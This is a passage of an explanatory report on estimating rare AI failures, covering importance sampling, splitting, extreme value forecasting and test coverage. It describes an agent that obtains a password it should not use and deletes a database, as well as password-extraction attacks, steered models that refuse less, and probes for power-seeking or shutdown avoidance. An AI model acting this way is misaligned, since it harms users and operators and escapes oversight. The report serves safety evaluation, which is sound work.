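Crisis conversations should therefore make up 0.00044 ÷ 0.01042 of the sample, or about 420 of the 10,000. This reduces the typical error of the overall rate from 70% to 52% of that rate. A proportional sample would need about 18,000 conversations to do the same. The typical error of the crisis estimate falls much more, from 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the 5% rate itself, to 1.1.

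The calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If the developer considers one failure in a crisis as serious as ten ordinary ones, the crisis group's standard deviation becomes ten times as large, and its best allocation rises to about 3,000. If she counts it as a hundred ordinary failures, the allocation is about 8,100.

She also has to identify crises before anyone grades the conversations, and she usually uses software to do it. A crisis that the software misses goes into the ordinary group, where each sampled conversation represents about 22 times as much traffic as one in the crisis group. If a single failure from a missed crisis turned up in that group's sample, it would add about 1 in 10,000 to an overall rate of only 2 in 10,000. The estimate is still right on average, but it can vary a lot from one sample to the next.

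The allocation formula needs rough estimates of failure rates in advance, and a small pilot study can give misleading ones. If the pilot includes 20 crisis conversations and all go well, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns no further sample to crises. Setting a minimum sample size for every group prevents this.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes how often individual cases occur, so it does not need a division into groups. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in that case and 0 if it doesn't. After N cases drawn from q, the estimate is

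failure rate ≈ (1/N) × sum of f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

A failure that the test makes 500 times as common counts for only 1/500.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about sleeping tablets. Its reply is dangerous one time in 1,000, in one of two equally likely ways. The developer has two possible tests, each using an altered version of the model that gives dangerous replies half the time.

| Reply | Real model (p) | Good test (q) | Bad test (q) |
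|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Recommends a double dose | 0.05% | 25% | 49.99% |
| Calls alcohol harmless | 0.05% | 25% | 0.01% |

In the good test, every dangerous reply has a weight of 0.05% ÷ 25%, or 0.002. About 500 of the 1,000 replies are dangerous, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, which is the correct 0.1%. The typical error is about 3% of that figure. Plain sampling would need about a million replies to match it.

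The bad test produces just as many dangerous replies, but nearly all of them recommend a double dose. In about 90% of tests with 1,000 replies, the reply about alcohol never appears, and the estimate is around 0.05%, half the true rate. If it appears once, its weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 0.55%. Over many tests these errors cancel out, but the typical error of one test is about 158%, compared with about 100% for plain sampling of 1,000 replies.

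The developer might not notice, because as long as the alcohol reply is missing, all the weights she sees are equal, which normally indicates a precise estimate. Yang and colleagues warn that a common check, the effective sample size, can look good while a whole class of failures is missing from the sample.

If the alcohol reply has zero probability under q, the estimate settles at 0.05% no matter how many replies she collects. The method is correct only if q is above zero for every failure that can occur in real use.

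The weights also require p(x). Nobody knows the probability that a particular person will write a particular message. For the model's own replies, though, the developer can calculate p(x) exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. This is a large part of why recent work on language models samples replies rather than users. Long replies remain difficult because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios of p to q at each word. If p and q differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 words, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 17,000.

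### Splitting

Splitting suits failures that develop in stages. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database in one run in a million. In each of those runs, it first finds that a permitted tool is broken and tries to work around it, then obtains a password it shouldn't use, and finally issues the delete command. One run in 100 reaches the first stage, and one in 100 of the runs that reach a stage goes on to the next.

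The developer starts 10,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first stage. She makes 100 copies of each and lets them continue with fresh random choices. About 100 of these 10,000 copies reach the next stage. After a third round, she multiplies the three rates and gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the copies behaved like independent runs, these 30,000 partial runs would give a typical error of about 17%. Plain sampling would need about 34 million complete runs for the same error. The real saving is smaller, because copies of the same run share a history and resemble one another.

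The developer needs a measure of progress towards failure and a way to save and restart runs. She can restart a simulation or a partly written reply, but not an interaction with a real user. The measure can also be wrong. If an agent sometimes deletes the database by accident, without ever obtaining a password, a developer who drops every run without a password will miss those deletions. She can avoid this bias by keeping some of the runs without a password and giving them more weight, but accidental deletions will then be about as hard to find as before.

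### Tests of aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers used related methods on aircraft and cars before anyone applied them to chatbots. ACAS X is software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it, a validation team searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

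In adaptive stress testing, reinforcement learning controls the chance events in a simulator, which here included models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. The search has to reach a near-collision, and it scores each step by the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near-collision gets the best score. Without this score, the search might return only extremely unlikely accidents. The team also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older collision-avoidance system it was meant to replace, and gave the results to the developers.

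A list of likely failures is useful for repairs, but it doesn't give a failure rate or certify the system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that neither stress testing nor estimating failure probabilities in simulation guarantees performance, because either can miss some scenarios. The review adds that researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to driverless cars and language models.

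To estimate a crash rate, the test has to keep track of probabilities, as importance sampling does. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this for driverless cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). The surrounding vehicles in their simulation behave as in recorded traffic most of the time. At certain moments, one selected vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability learned by a neural network. Each crash then counts according to how likely the same events would have been in ordinary traffic.

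On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 accelerated tests, compared with about 1.6 in 10 million under ordinary traffic. Each crash in an accelerated test therefore counts, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash when estimating the ordinary rate. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 accelerated tests to reach the same precision as 190 million ordinary ones, or about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was about 2,400 times at a simulated German roundabout, and ranged from a thousand to a hundred thousand times across their experiments. They also ran a real car on test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic.

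Their experiments also included a poor choice of q. One version of the training steadily raised the number of crashes in the test, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. The researchers could detect this because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. A developer who uses the method to avoid such a long run would not have that check.

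Later work, such as *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has tried to make the tests more flexible. The driving data still limits the method. Feng and colleagues compared their accelerated tests with a simulation built from recorded traffic. If the recordings contain no highway patrol car holding back traffic, neither simulation will contain one, and the two crash rates can match exactly even though both omit the situation that caused problems for Waymo's cars in November 2026.

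### Rare replies to a known prompt

For language models, most of the new methods estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces an unwanted reply. A few samples per prompt can miss unwanted replies that are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when it was sampled 10,000 times per request.

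The size of that jump depends on the software that judged the replies. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of safe requests. More efficient sampling can't remove this error, because these methods all estimate how often the judge flags a reply, whether or not the reply is harmful.

To make harmful replies more common, Angell and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity while it writes. They calculated these numbers from the difference between its activity on safe and unsafe examples. The steered model refuses less often, and importance weights correct for the change. They could also blend the steered model with the original, which ensures q is never zero for a reply the original could write.

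In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (February 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues sample rare outputs without altering the model. They cut a finished text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that makes extreme texts more likely to be kept. They repeat this many times and correct for the bias afterwards. Their main example used a tiny model trained on children's stories, with hard-to-read text as the unwanted event. Some of the rarest texts repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

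In September, Yang and colleagues introduced iterative unalignment, which retrains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the software adjusts the penalty's strength based on how unequal the sample weights become. The developer must supply a training signal that steers the copy towards the event. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the developer could reward any text that makes a delete command more likely. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, but one that leaves out some kinds of failure is worse, because the copy may rarely or never produce them.

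*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applies weighted ensembles, a form of splitting, to language models. The original model writes many replies at once. At several checkpoints, software groups the unfinished replies by how they seem to be developing. It copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number, then adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average however the software forms the groups, but good groups make it more precise.

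| Study | Models | Reported result compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Probabilities orders of magnitude lower for the same amount of generated text |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters | 10–20 times fewer samples; 500 samples for rates around 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | On GPT-2 Small, over 800 times less computing for events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million |
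| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | About 2 times fewer samples at best in the main story test |

These savings can't be used to rank the methods, because the events differed and rarer events allow larger savings. The largest saving also comes from the simplest kind of event, the appearance of a particular word such as "Sorceress" in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could work out the true probabilities precisely, so their results are the best checked. With 128 samples after training, 95% of their estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. That is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a doubling of the probability.

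The savings shrank when the event required several words. For texts containing "the", "was" and "village" in any order, which occur about 8 times in 100,000, training the copy took more compute than it saved. Dangerous advice can take many more forms than a combination of three words can, so the factor of 800 probably won't apply to it.

Angell and colleagues studied failures closer to those that worry developers, but had less data to check their estimates against. They compared the estimates with 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests where those samples contained no harmful reply. The check therefore covers rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Their method also produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which nobody has verified.

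In the story test by Liu and colleagues, whether splitting helped depended on how the groups were chosen. The test looked for toxic stories, which had a true rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. Splitting halved the number of samples needed when the groups were based on the model's internal activity early on and the judge's score later. Using the judge's score alone took more than twice as many samples as plain sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic.

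Liu and colleagues also report errors of 14–26% on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 31–129% for the steering method. But those failures occurred in 0.25–3.8% of replies. By the 1/√(np) rule, plain sampling with the same total number of replies would typically have been off by about 7–28%, so a developer hardly needs a special method at such rates.

A stronger reason to use weighted ensembles is that definitions of failure change. Clinicians might decide, for example, that a reply with a crisis line followed by a farewell note should count as harmful after all. A q tuned to the old definition rarely produces the cases that the new definition adds. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the steering method's estimate was 58% too low, while most versions of their own method were within about 2%.

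Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate rare failures by extrapolation instead of reweighting samples. They blend a model with a version of it that no longer refuses, measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. On the small model Qwen 3 4B, they could distinguish requests that rarely caused failures from those that caused none in 100,000 replies, using up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling. However, the trend isn't guaranteed to stay straight where it can't be measured, and they note that it may break in other settings.

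### What a fixed prompt leaves out

Each of these estimates applies to a single prompt. Suppose a developer finds that the question "Can I double my dose of sleeping tablets?" leads to a dangerous reply once in 10 million times. She has learned about a rare output in a situation she already knew. Her estimate doesn't apply if the same question comes at the end of a two-hundred-message conversation, because the model's probabilities are different there.

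Much smaller changes can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reply about twice in 10,000 tries. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimated rate was 45%. A typical rewording changes the rate less, but a developer who relied on the original wording alone would have underestimated the rate for the worst one by a factor of about 2,000, however precise her measurement.

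She can combine the methods by drawing many prompts from each condition, estimating the elicitation probability for each prompt, and weighting each condition's average by its share of the traffic. That gives a much better estimate, but only for conditions she has prompts from.

In principle she could also apply importance sampling to the prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* does this for small models by searching for inputs that lead to a rare output. But the method requires a formally specified input distribution, which gives the probability of each possible prompt. Researchers can specify one for artificial text, but nobody has one for messages from people in distress.

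Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the missing rule with a simulated user who responds to the model over several turns. Their tests covered only single messages to models that do not reason before they answer. The estimate would then depend on what the simulated user can write. One of Ash's real users invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm. If the simulated user never invents a code, q is zero for conversations that use one, and the estimate leaves out any failures in them.

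## Forecasting the worst failures from a small test

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions about medicines, reads one reply to each and finds no dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 300 dangerous answers in 100,000 uses. The developer can learn more from the same questions by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest inputs in a small test to forecast how risky the worst input will be among many more. This method can start from a test in which nothing went wrong, whereas importance sampling has to make failures common to count them.

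### From ten scores to a forecast

The forecast starts with each input's elicitation probability, p. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 3 of 1,000 replies to the same question, p is about 0.3%. Someone who reads a single reply will almost certainly see a safe answer and record a pass.

The developer ranks her 1,000 questions by p. The highest value is an estimate for the worst 1 in 1,000 questions, and the tenth highest is an estimate for the worst 1 in 100. She then converts each p into a score:

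score = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms

She plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line and extends it to rarer questions.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 questions has p = 0.1% and the worst 1 in 1,000 has p = 1%. As powers of ten, these are 10^−3 and 10^−2, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the score follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current size each time the questions become ten times as rare.

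| How rare the question is | p as a power of ten | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 10^−3 | 0.1% | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 10^−2 | 1% | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 10^−1.33 | 4.6% | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 10^−0.89 | 13% | −0.72 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 10^−0.59 | 26% | −0.31 |

After a test of 1,000 questions, the developer would therefore expect the worst question in 100,000 to produce a dangerous answer about 13% of the time. The double logarithm keeps the forecast from exceeding 100%. If she had assumed that p rises tenfold at each step, she would have forecast 100% at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 1,000% at 1 in a million.

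Researchers can use the same line to estimate how common very risky inputs are, such as those with p above 50%, and how likely at least one failure is across all uses. The chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single input is very risky. If each of 100,000 inputs has a p of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them fails.

### Why the scores might follow a line

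Averages of many random numbers tend towards a bell curve, whatever the numbers describe. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for the largest of many random numbers, which under fairly general conditions follows one of only three patterns as the sample grows. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, high values become rarer at a steady rate. In the example, each step of 0.41 in the score leaves a tenth as many questions above it, so the developer's plot shows a straight line.

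Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this kind of forecasting to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold the water is further down. The pattern may not hold at greater depths, for example if there is a cold spring at the bottom, and a forecast of rare failures could go wrong in the same way.

Extreme value theory does not prove that a chatbot's scores follow the Gumbel pattern, or that a test of 1,000 inputs reaches far enough for the line to be straight. Jones and colleagues expected the pattern partly by analogy with training, where a language model's error falls along a predictable curve as developers use more computing power. Searching more inputs for the riskiest one is a little like using more computing power. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but tests have to show whether it works.

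### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic, all meant to obtain harmful information. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared the forecast with the highest p they measured. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic made them.

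The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low in 72%.

Underestimates matter more here because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while overestimates mostly waste her time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for such estimates that can penalise the two kinds of error differently. If it penalises underestimates more, a method that is too high two times out of three may be preferable to one that is right on average.

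However, the average error was large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. These errors are less alarming than they sound because, to save computing, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which tends to be tiny. Forecasting one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion is an error of a factor of 1,000, but neither probability would worry a developer much.

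In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key term that an attacker would need. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for the assumption that later prompts would be no worse than the worst one in the test. In cases where no test prompt had a p above 50% but a later one did, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time. That would be useful to a developer, but it misses too many cases for her to rely on the forecast alone.

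Jones and colleagues also generated about 100,000 ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The forecast's advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the forecast was off by 14 points and the baseline by 18. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does as an agent.

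None of these tests extended the line as far as a large company would need to. Jones and colleagues went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six. As they argue, this is only a little further along the same plot, but a slight bend in the line that does no harm over two orders of magnitude can make the forecast badly wrong over six.

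### A kind of input that the test lacks

Jones and colleagues assume that the test inputs and the later inputs come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may apply it in new settings. A forecast from 1,000 calm daytime questions applies to 100,000 questions of the same kind, but it could be worthless if the distribution shifts.

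The forecast can fail even when the assumption holds. Return to the questions about medicines, and suppose that 1 in 20,000 comes at the end of a very long conversation, where the chatbot gives a dangerous answer 90% of the time. The developer draws her 1,000 questions at random from real traffic, exactly as she should. The chance that none of them is of this kind is

(1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 95%

The next 100,000 uses will contain about five such questions, and there is a 99% chance of at least one. She forecast 13% for the worst question, but the true figure is 90%. The forecast can be this wrong even if her measurements are exact and the ten points lie perfectly on a line, because the line describes only the ordinary questions. In the 5% of tests that include a question from a long conversation, she sees the danger directly and hardly needs a forecast.

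A larger test would help, but she would need about 60,000 questions for a 95% chance of including at least one such question. That is more than half the number of uses she wants to forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that when a kind of input is missing from the test, the forecast is too low by the difference between that kind's highest score and the highest score among the ordinary inputs. If the ordinary inputs carry little information about the rare kind, no better method of drawing the line can correct this error.

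It is also hard to rule out the problem by comparing the test with real traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. In the example, 19,999 of every 20,000 questions are ordinary, so a comparison of topics, languages and lengths could easily show a close match.

One of their experiments resembles a test under calm conditions. They told a small language model to keep a password secret, then forecast the probability that the most effective of several hundred prompts would extract it. When the test prompts came from the same mix as the later ones, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 60. When they tested with only the mildest family of prompts and kept the others for later, the typical error grew to a factor of about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

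Other good results provide little evidence about missing kinds of request. Angell and colleagues, whose importance sampling method measures p with fewer replies, then used extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen requests. They took 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 versions to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment. Almost every request therefore had some rewordings in the test, and the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test. The experiment shows that the two methods can work together, but it barely tested whether a missing kind of request would make the forecast wrong.

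### Noise, bends and missing kinds

A forecast can also be wrong when the test includes every kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into parts:

forecast − true highest score ≈ noise + effect of a bend − gap from a missing kind

The noise comes from chance in which questions are drawn for the test. The riskiest of 1,000 test questions may really be a 1-in-5,000 question or only a 1-in-300 one, but the developer always plots it at about 1 in 1,000. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. When the line is fitted to ten points, the noise makes it too steep on average, so forecasts tend to be too high. If the deployment is 100 times as large as the test and the true scores lie exactly on a line, the average forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs matches the score of the worst of about 460,000.

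This tendency probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's work, describes it as an error on the side of safety. It is not a dependable margin, however, because its size depends on how many points a developer fits and how far she extends the line, and a single forecast can still be much too low by chance. Plotting the points at slightly different positions removes the average error but not the scatter.

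The forecast is too low for a model whose riskiest scores rise faster than a straight line, and too high for one whose riskiest scores level off. Fitting more than ten points reduces the noise but brings in more ordinary inputs, whose scores may follow a different slope.

Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, that were marked as toxic in the collection's moderation data. They tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from tests of 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model did worst, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Results did not consistently improve or worsen with model size.

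This is good evidence that the method can underestimate real risks, but the test was very small, with only forty-four prompts. Choosing each model's worst deployment size also makes the errors look larger than they would at a size fixed in advance, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. The result doesn't show that a missing kind caused the underestimates, since scores that bend upwards would have the same effect.

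Results were more mixed with larger tests. For the smallest Qwen3 model and a similar measure of offensive first words, forecasts for deployments ten times as large as the test were too low on average from 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and clearly too high from 25,000. Forecasts for some other properties of WildChat conversations, such as their toxicity, were also mostly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that those scores level off near a maximum, beyond the range that the test reaches. A developer who has checked the method on one behaviour therefore can't assume that its errors will be the same size, or even in the same direction, on another.

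### Training a model to fail predictably

If no forecaster can predict a rare kind of failure from ordinary inputs, a developer could try changing the model instead. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training it so that the line accurately predicts its worst failures. They take a large set of inputs, including rare and dangerous ones, and split it at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test, measure its error in predicting the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error. They repeat this with a new split each time.

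A model can also become more predictable by getting worse everywhere. In an early version of the password experiment, the forecasts improved a lot, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore block any adjustment aimed directly at raising an input's risk, and penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

In the main password experiment, only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks that software had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the new method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on average, while training the model directly not to leak reduced it less than sixfold. Squaring the error makes the improvement look larger, but the typical forecast still went from being wrong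 by a factor of about 60 to a factor of less than 2.

Both kinds of training also cut the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes the better forecast less useful. A developer gains little from knowing whether the worst prompt extracts the password with probability 10^−41 or 10^−43. Schwarzer and Niekum checked that the leaks had not moved to a later part of the reply, where their score would miss them. In 8,064 replies per model from a larger version, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained models never did.

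The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. Training for predictable failures reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, but simply training the agent to do better reduced it 15-fold. The new method did better only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, when its reduction was 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for the simpler training. It also improved the agent's ordinary performance more.

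The method was harder to apply to real prompts. In the first runs on toxic WildChat messages, the penalty meant to protect ordinary behaviour acted on the wrong part of the reply, and the models ended up producing mostly asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum rightly don't count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. After a gentler version of the training, the small Qwen3 model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This training reduced the forecast's squared error 3.2-fold and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The gain is smaller than in the password experiment, but it is probably a better guide to what developers could expect from a model they still want to use.

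The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and their language experiments scored only the first word or so of each reply. The method's main limit, though, is that the developer has to include the rare kind of input in training, and they tested only kinds that had been included. A developer who has never thought of very long conversations can't train the model to fail predictably in them. The method is better suited to a developer who already has a large and varied collection of dangerous inputs and needs many later forecasts from small tests, for example one for each new product built on the same model.

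### One line for each condition

Once a developer knows of a risky condition, she can test it separately. If she draws 1,000 questions only from very long conversations, she will find the 90% failure rate at once. For a less extreme condition, she could fit a line to its ten highest scores and forecast the worst of 100,000 such questions, without ordinary questions affecting the slope. Separate tests require more replies, because 1,000 questions with 100 replies each add up to 100,000 replies per condition. She could reduce that number by generating fewer replies to the least risky questions, since only the ten highest scores affect the line.

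She can also keep forecasting after the release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest p among real inputs as they arrive and using the line to estimate how much longer the system can run before a serious failure becomes likely. The data would then include new kinds of input as people begin to use them. The warning might still come too late for a kind of input with a p of 90%, because the first such question will probably get a dangerous answer before anyone has measured its p.

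## Finding the conditions that the data lacks

A developer can test very long conversations separately only if she has thought of them. To find conditions she hasn't thought of, she can list conditions in advance, compare the list with her logs and tests, estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen, and then use sources that don't depend on routine sampling.

### Listing conditions in advance

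Makers of driverless cars write down where a car may operate. BSI, the British standards body, defines a car's "operational design domain" as the conditions for which engineers designed the driving system, including any limits on the time of day (*Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). BSI uses "target operational domain" for the conditions that a car may actually meet in service. Some of these can lie outside the design domain, such as a hailstorm for a car designed for dry roads.

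Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes such statements for AI systems in general. She argues that without one, nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many uses. Her scheme has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age, and the assets at stake. For each application, assessors go through the combinations and write down the hazards. The categories do not include the hour or the length of a conversation, but Khlaaf encourages developers to add their own.

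A self-driving car can be designed not to drive in snow, but a chatbot receives whatever people type and can't detect whether they have slept. A statement of the chatbot's operating conditions is therefore more useful as a list of conditions to test than as a limit on where it operates. Nobody can write down every situation, even for driving, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, so the list has to use broad factors.

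Suppose the developer chooses the user's state, the number of messages and the hour as factors, and gives each three values. That makes 27 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different factors occurs together in at least one test, and nine tests are enough for that.

| Test | User's state | Messages | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Composed | Up to 5 | Day |
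| 2 | Composed | 6–50 | Evening |
| 3 | Composed | Over 50 | Night |
| 4 | Exhausted | Up to 5 | Evening |
| 5 | Exhausted | 6–50 | Night |
| 6 | Exhausted | Over 50 | Day |
| 7 | In crisis | Up to 5 | Night |
| 8 | In crisis | 6–50 | Day |
| 9 | In crisis | Over 50 | Evening |

Covering every pair of settings takes far fewer tests than covering every combination, and the difference grows quickly with more factors. A machine with 20 controls, each with ten settings, has 10^20 combinations, but fewer than 200 well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

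Pairwise testing works well for much ordinary software. NIST, the American standards agency, reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. But NIST also warns that testing pairs is not enough. The nine tests above leave out a person in crisis who is more than 50 messages into a conversation at night, although every pair in that description appears in the table. Adding this case as a tenth test would still leave 17 combinations untested. With so few factors, the developer would do better to test all 27.

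*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers have begun to use these methods on language models. But NIST's pattern comes from ordinary software, and a chatbot's failures may involve more factors. A chatbot may also answer the same message well nine times and badly the tenth, so one conversation per row is far too few. To rule out a failure rate above 1% in any row, she would need about 300 failure-free conversations per row, or 8,100 for all 27 rows.

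The choice of factors matters more than the arithmetic. *ASTRAL* (2025), a tool that generates safety tests for language models, combines harm categories, persuasion techniques and writing styles such as slang or misspellings. These factors describe the message more than the writer's situation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how 18 chatbots respond to teenagers, comes closer to a table of conditions. Its 106 scenarios, prepared with clinicians' advice, have variants in which the teenager discloses less, declines help or objects to a safety limit. It also scores individual turns in its 32,555 conversations, so it can distinguish a harmful reply from a good one that came too late.

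### Comparing logs with test sets

Once the developer has a table, she can sort her logs and test sets into its cells and compare the shares in each cell. She should use the same classifier for both, because two classifiers that label "crisis" differently would make the shares differ even if the data did not.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) measures such gaps as the share of one dataset's pairs that are missing from the other. The table above has 27 possible pairs of values. If all 27 occur in the logs and three are missing from the tests, the measure is 3 ÷ 27, or 11%.

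To see whether missing pairs matter, Cody and colleagues trained a neural network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At 15 degrees, it recognised 96% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training and 81% of those with a missing pair. At 45 degrees, it recognised 49% and 18%. The network did worse on images with missing pairs, but at 45 degrees it was unreliable even on images without them.

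The measure also depended on which factors the researchers chose. When they left out the one that grouped images by overall appearance, the link between coverage and accuracy disappeared. A chatbot developer could have the same problem if she recorded topic and language but not conversation length. Her tests might then cover every pair in the table and still include no long conversations.

The comparison also needs a suitable standard. Besides counting crisis queries, Rajkomar and colleagues compared their six health benchmarks with visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Managing chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the benchmark queries but was the main reason for 39% of the visits. For preventive care, the figures were 2.7% and 23%. The benchmarks therefore differ from medical practice, but office visits may not be the right standard, because people may ask a chatbot different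 questions than they ask a doctor.

Real conversations are a better standard for finding what the data lacks. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) sorted benchmarks and real conversations about climate change by topic, intent and form. The benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts, while users more often wanted broad, practical knowledge and structured explanations.

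Filtering logs can hide gaps in a test set. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) started with 34,919 real conversations with a companion chatbot and kept 30,312 after removing acute crises, scenarios outside the study's scope and conversations without the necessary labels. There can be good reasons to exclude crises from a study, but if a test set also lacked them, comparing it with the remaining conversations would not reveal the gap. OpenAI left temporary chats and attachments out of its replays, which could hide a gap in the same way.

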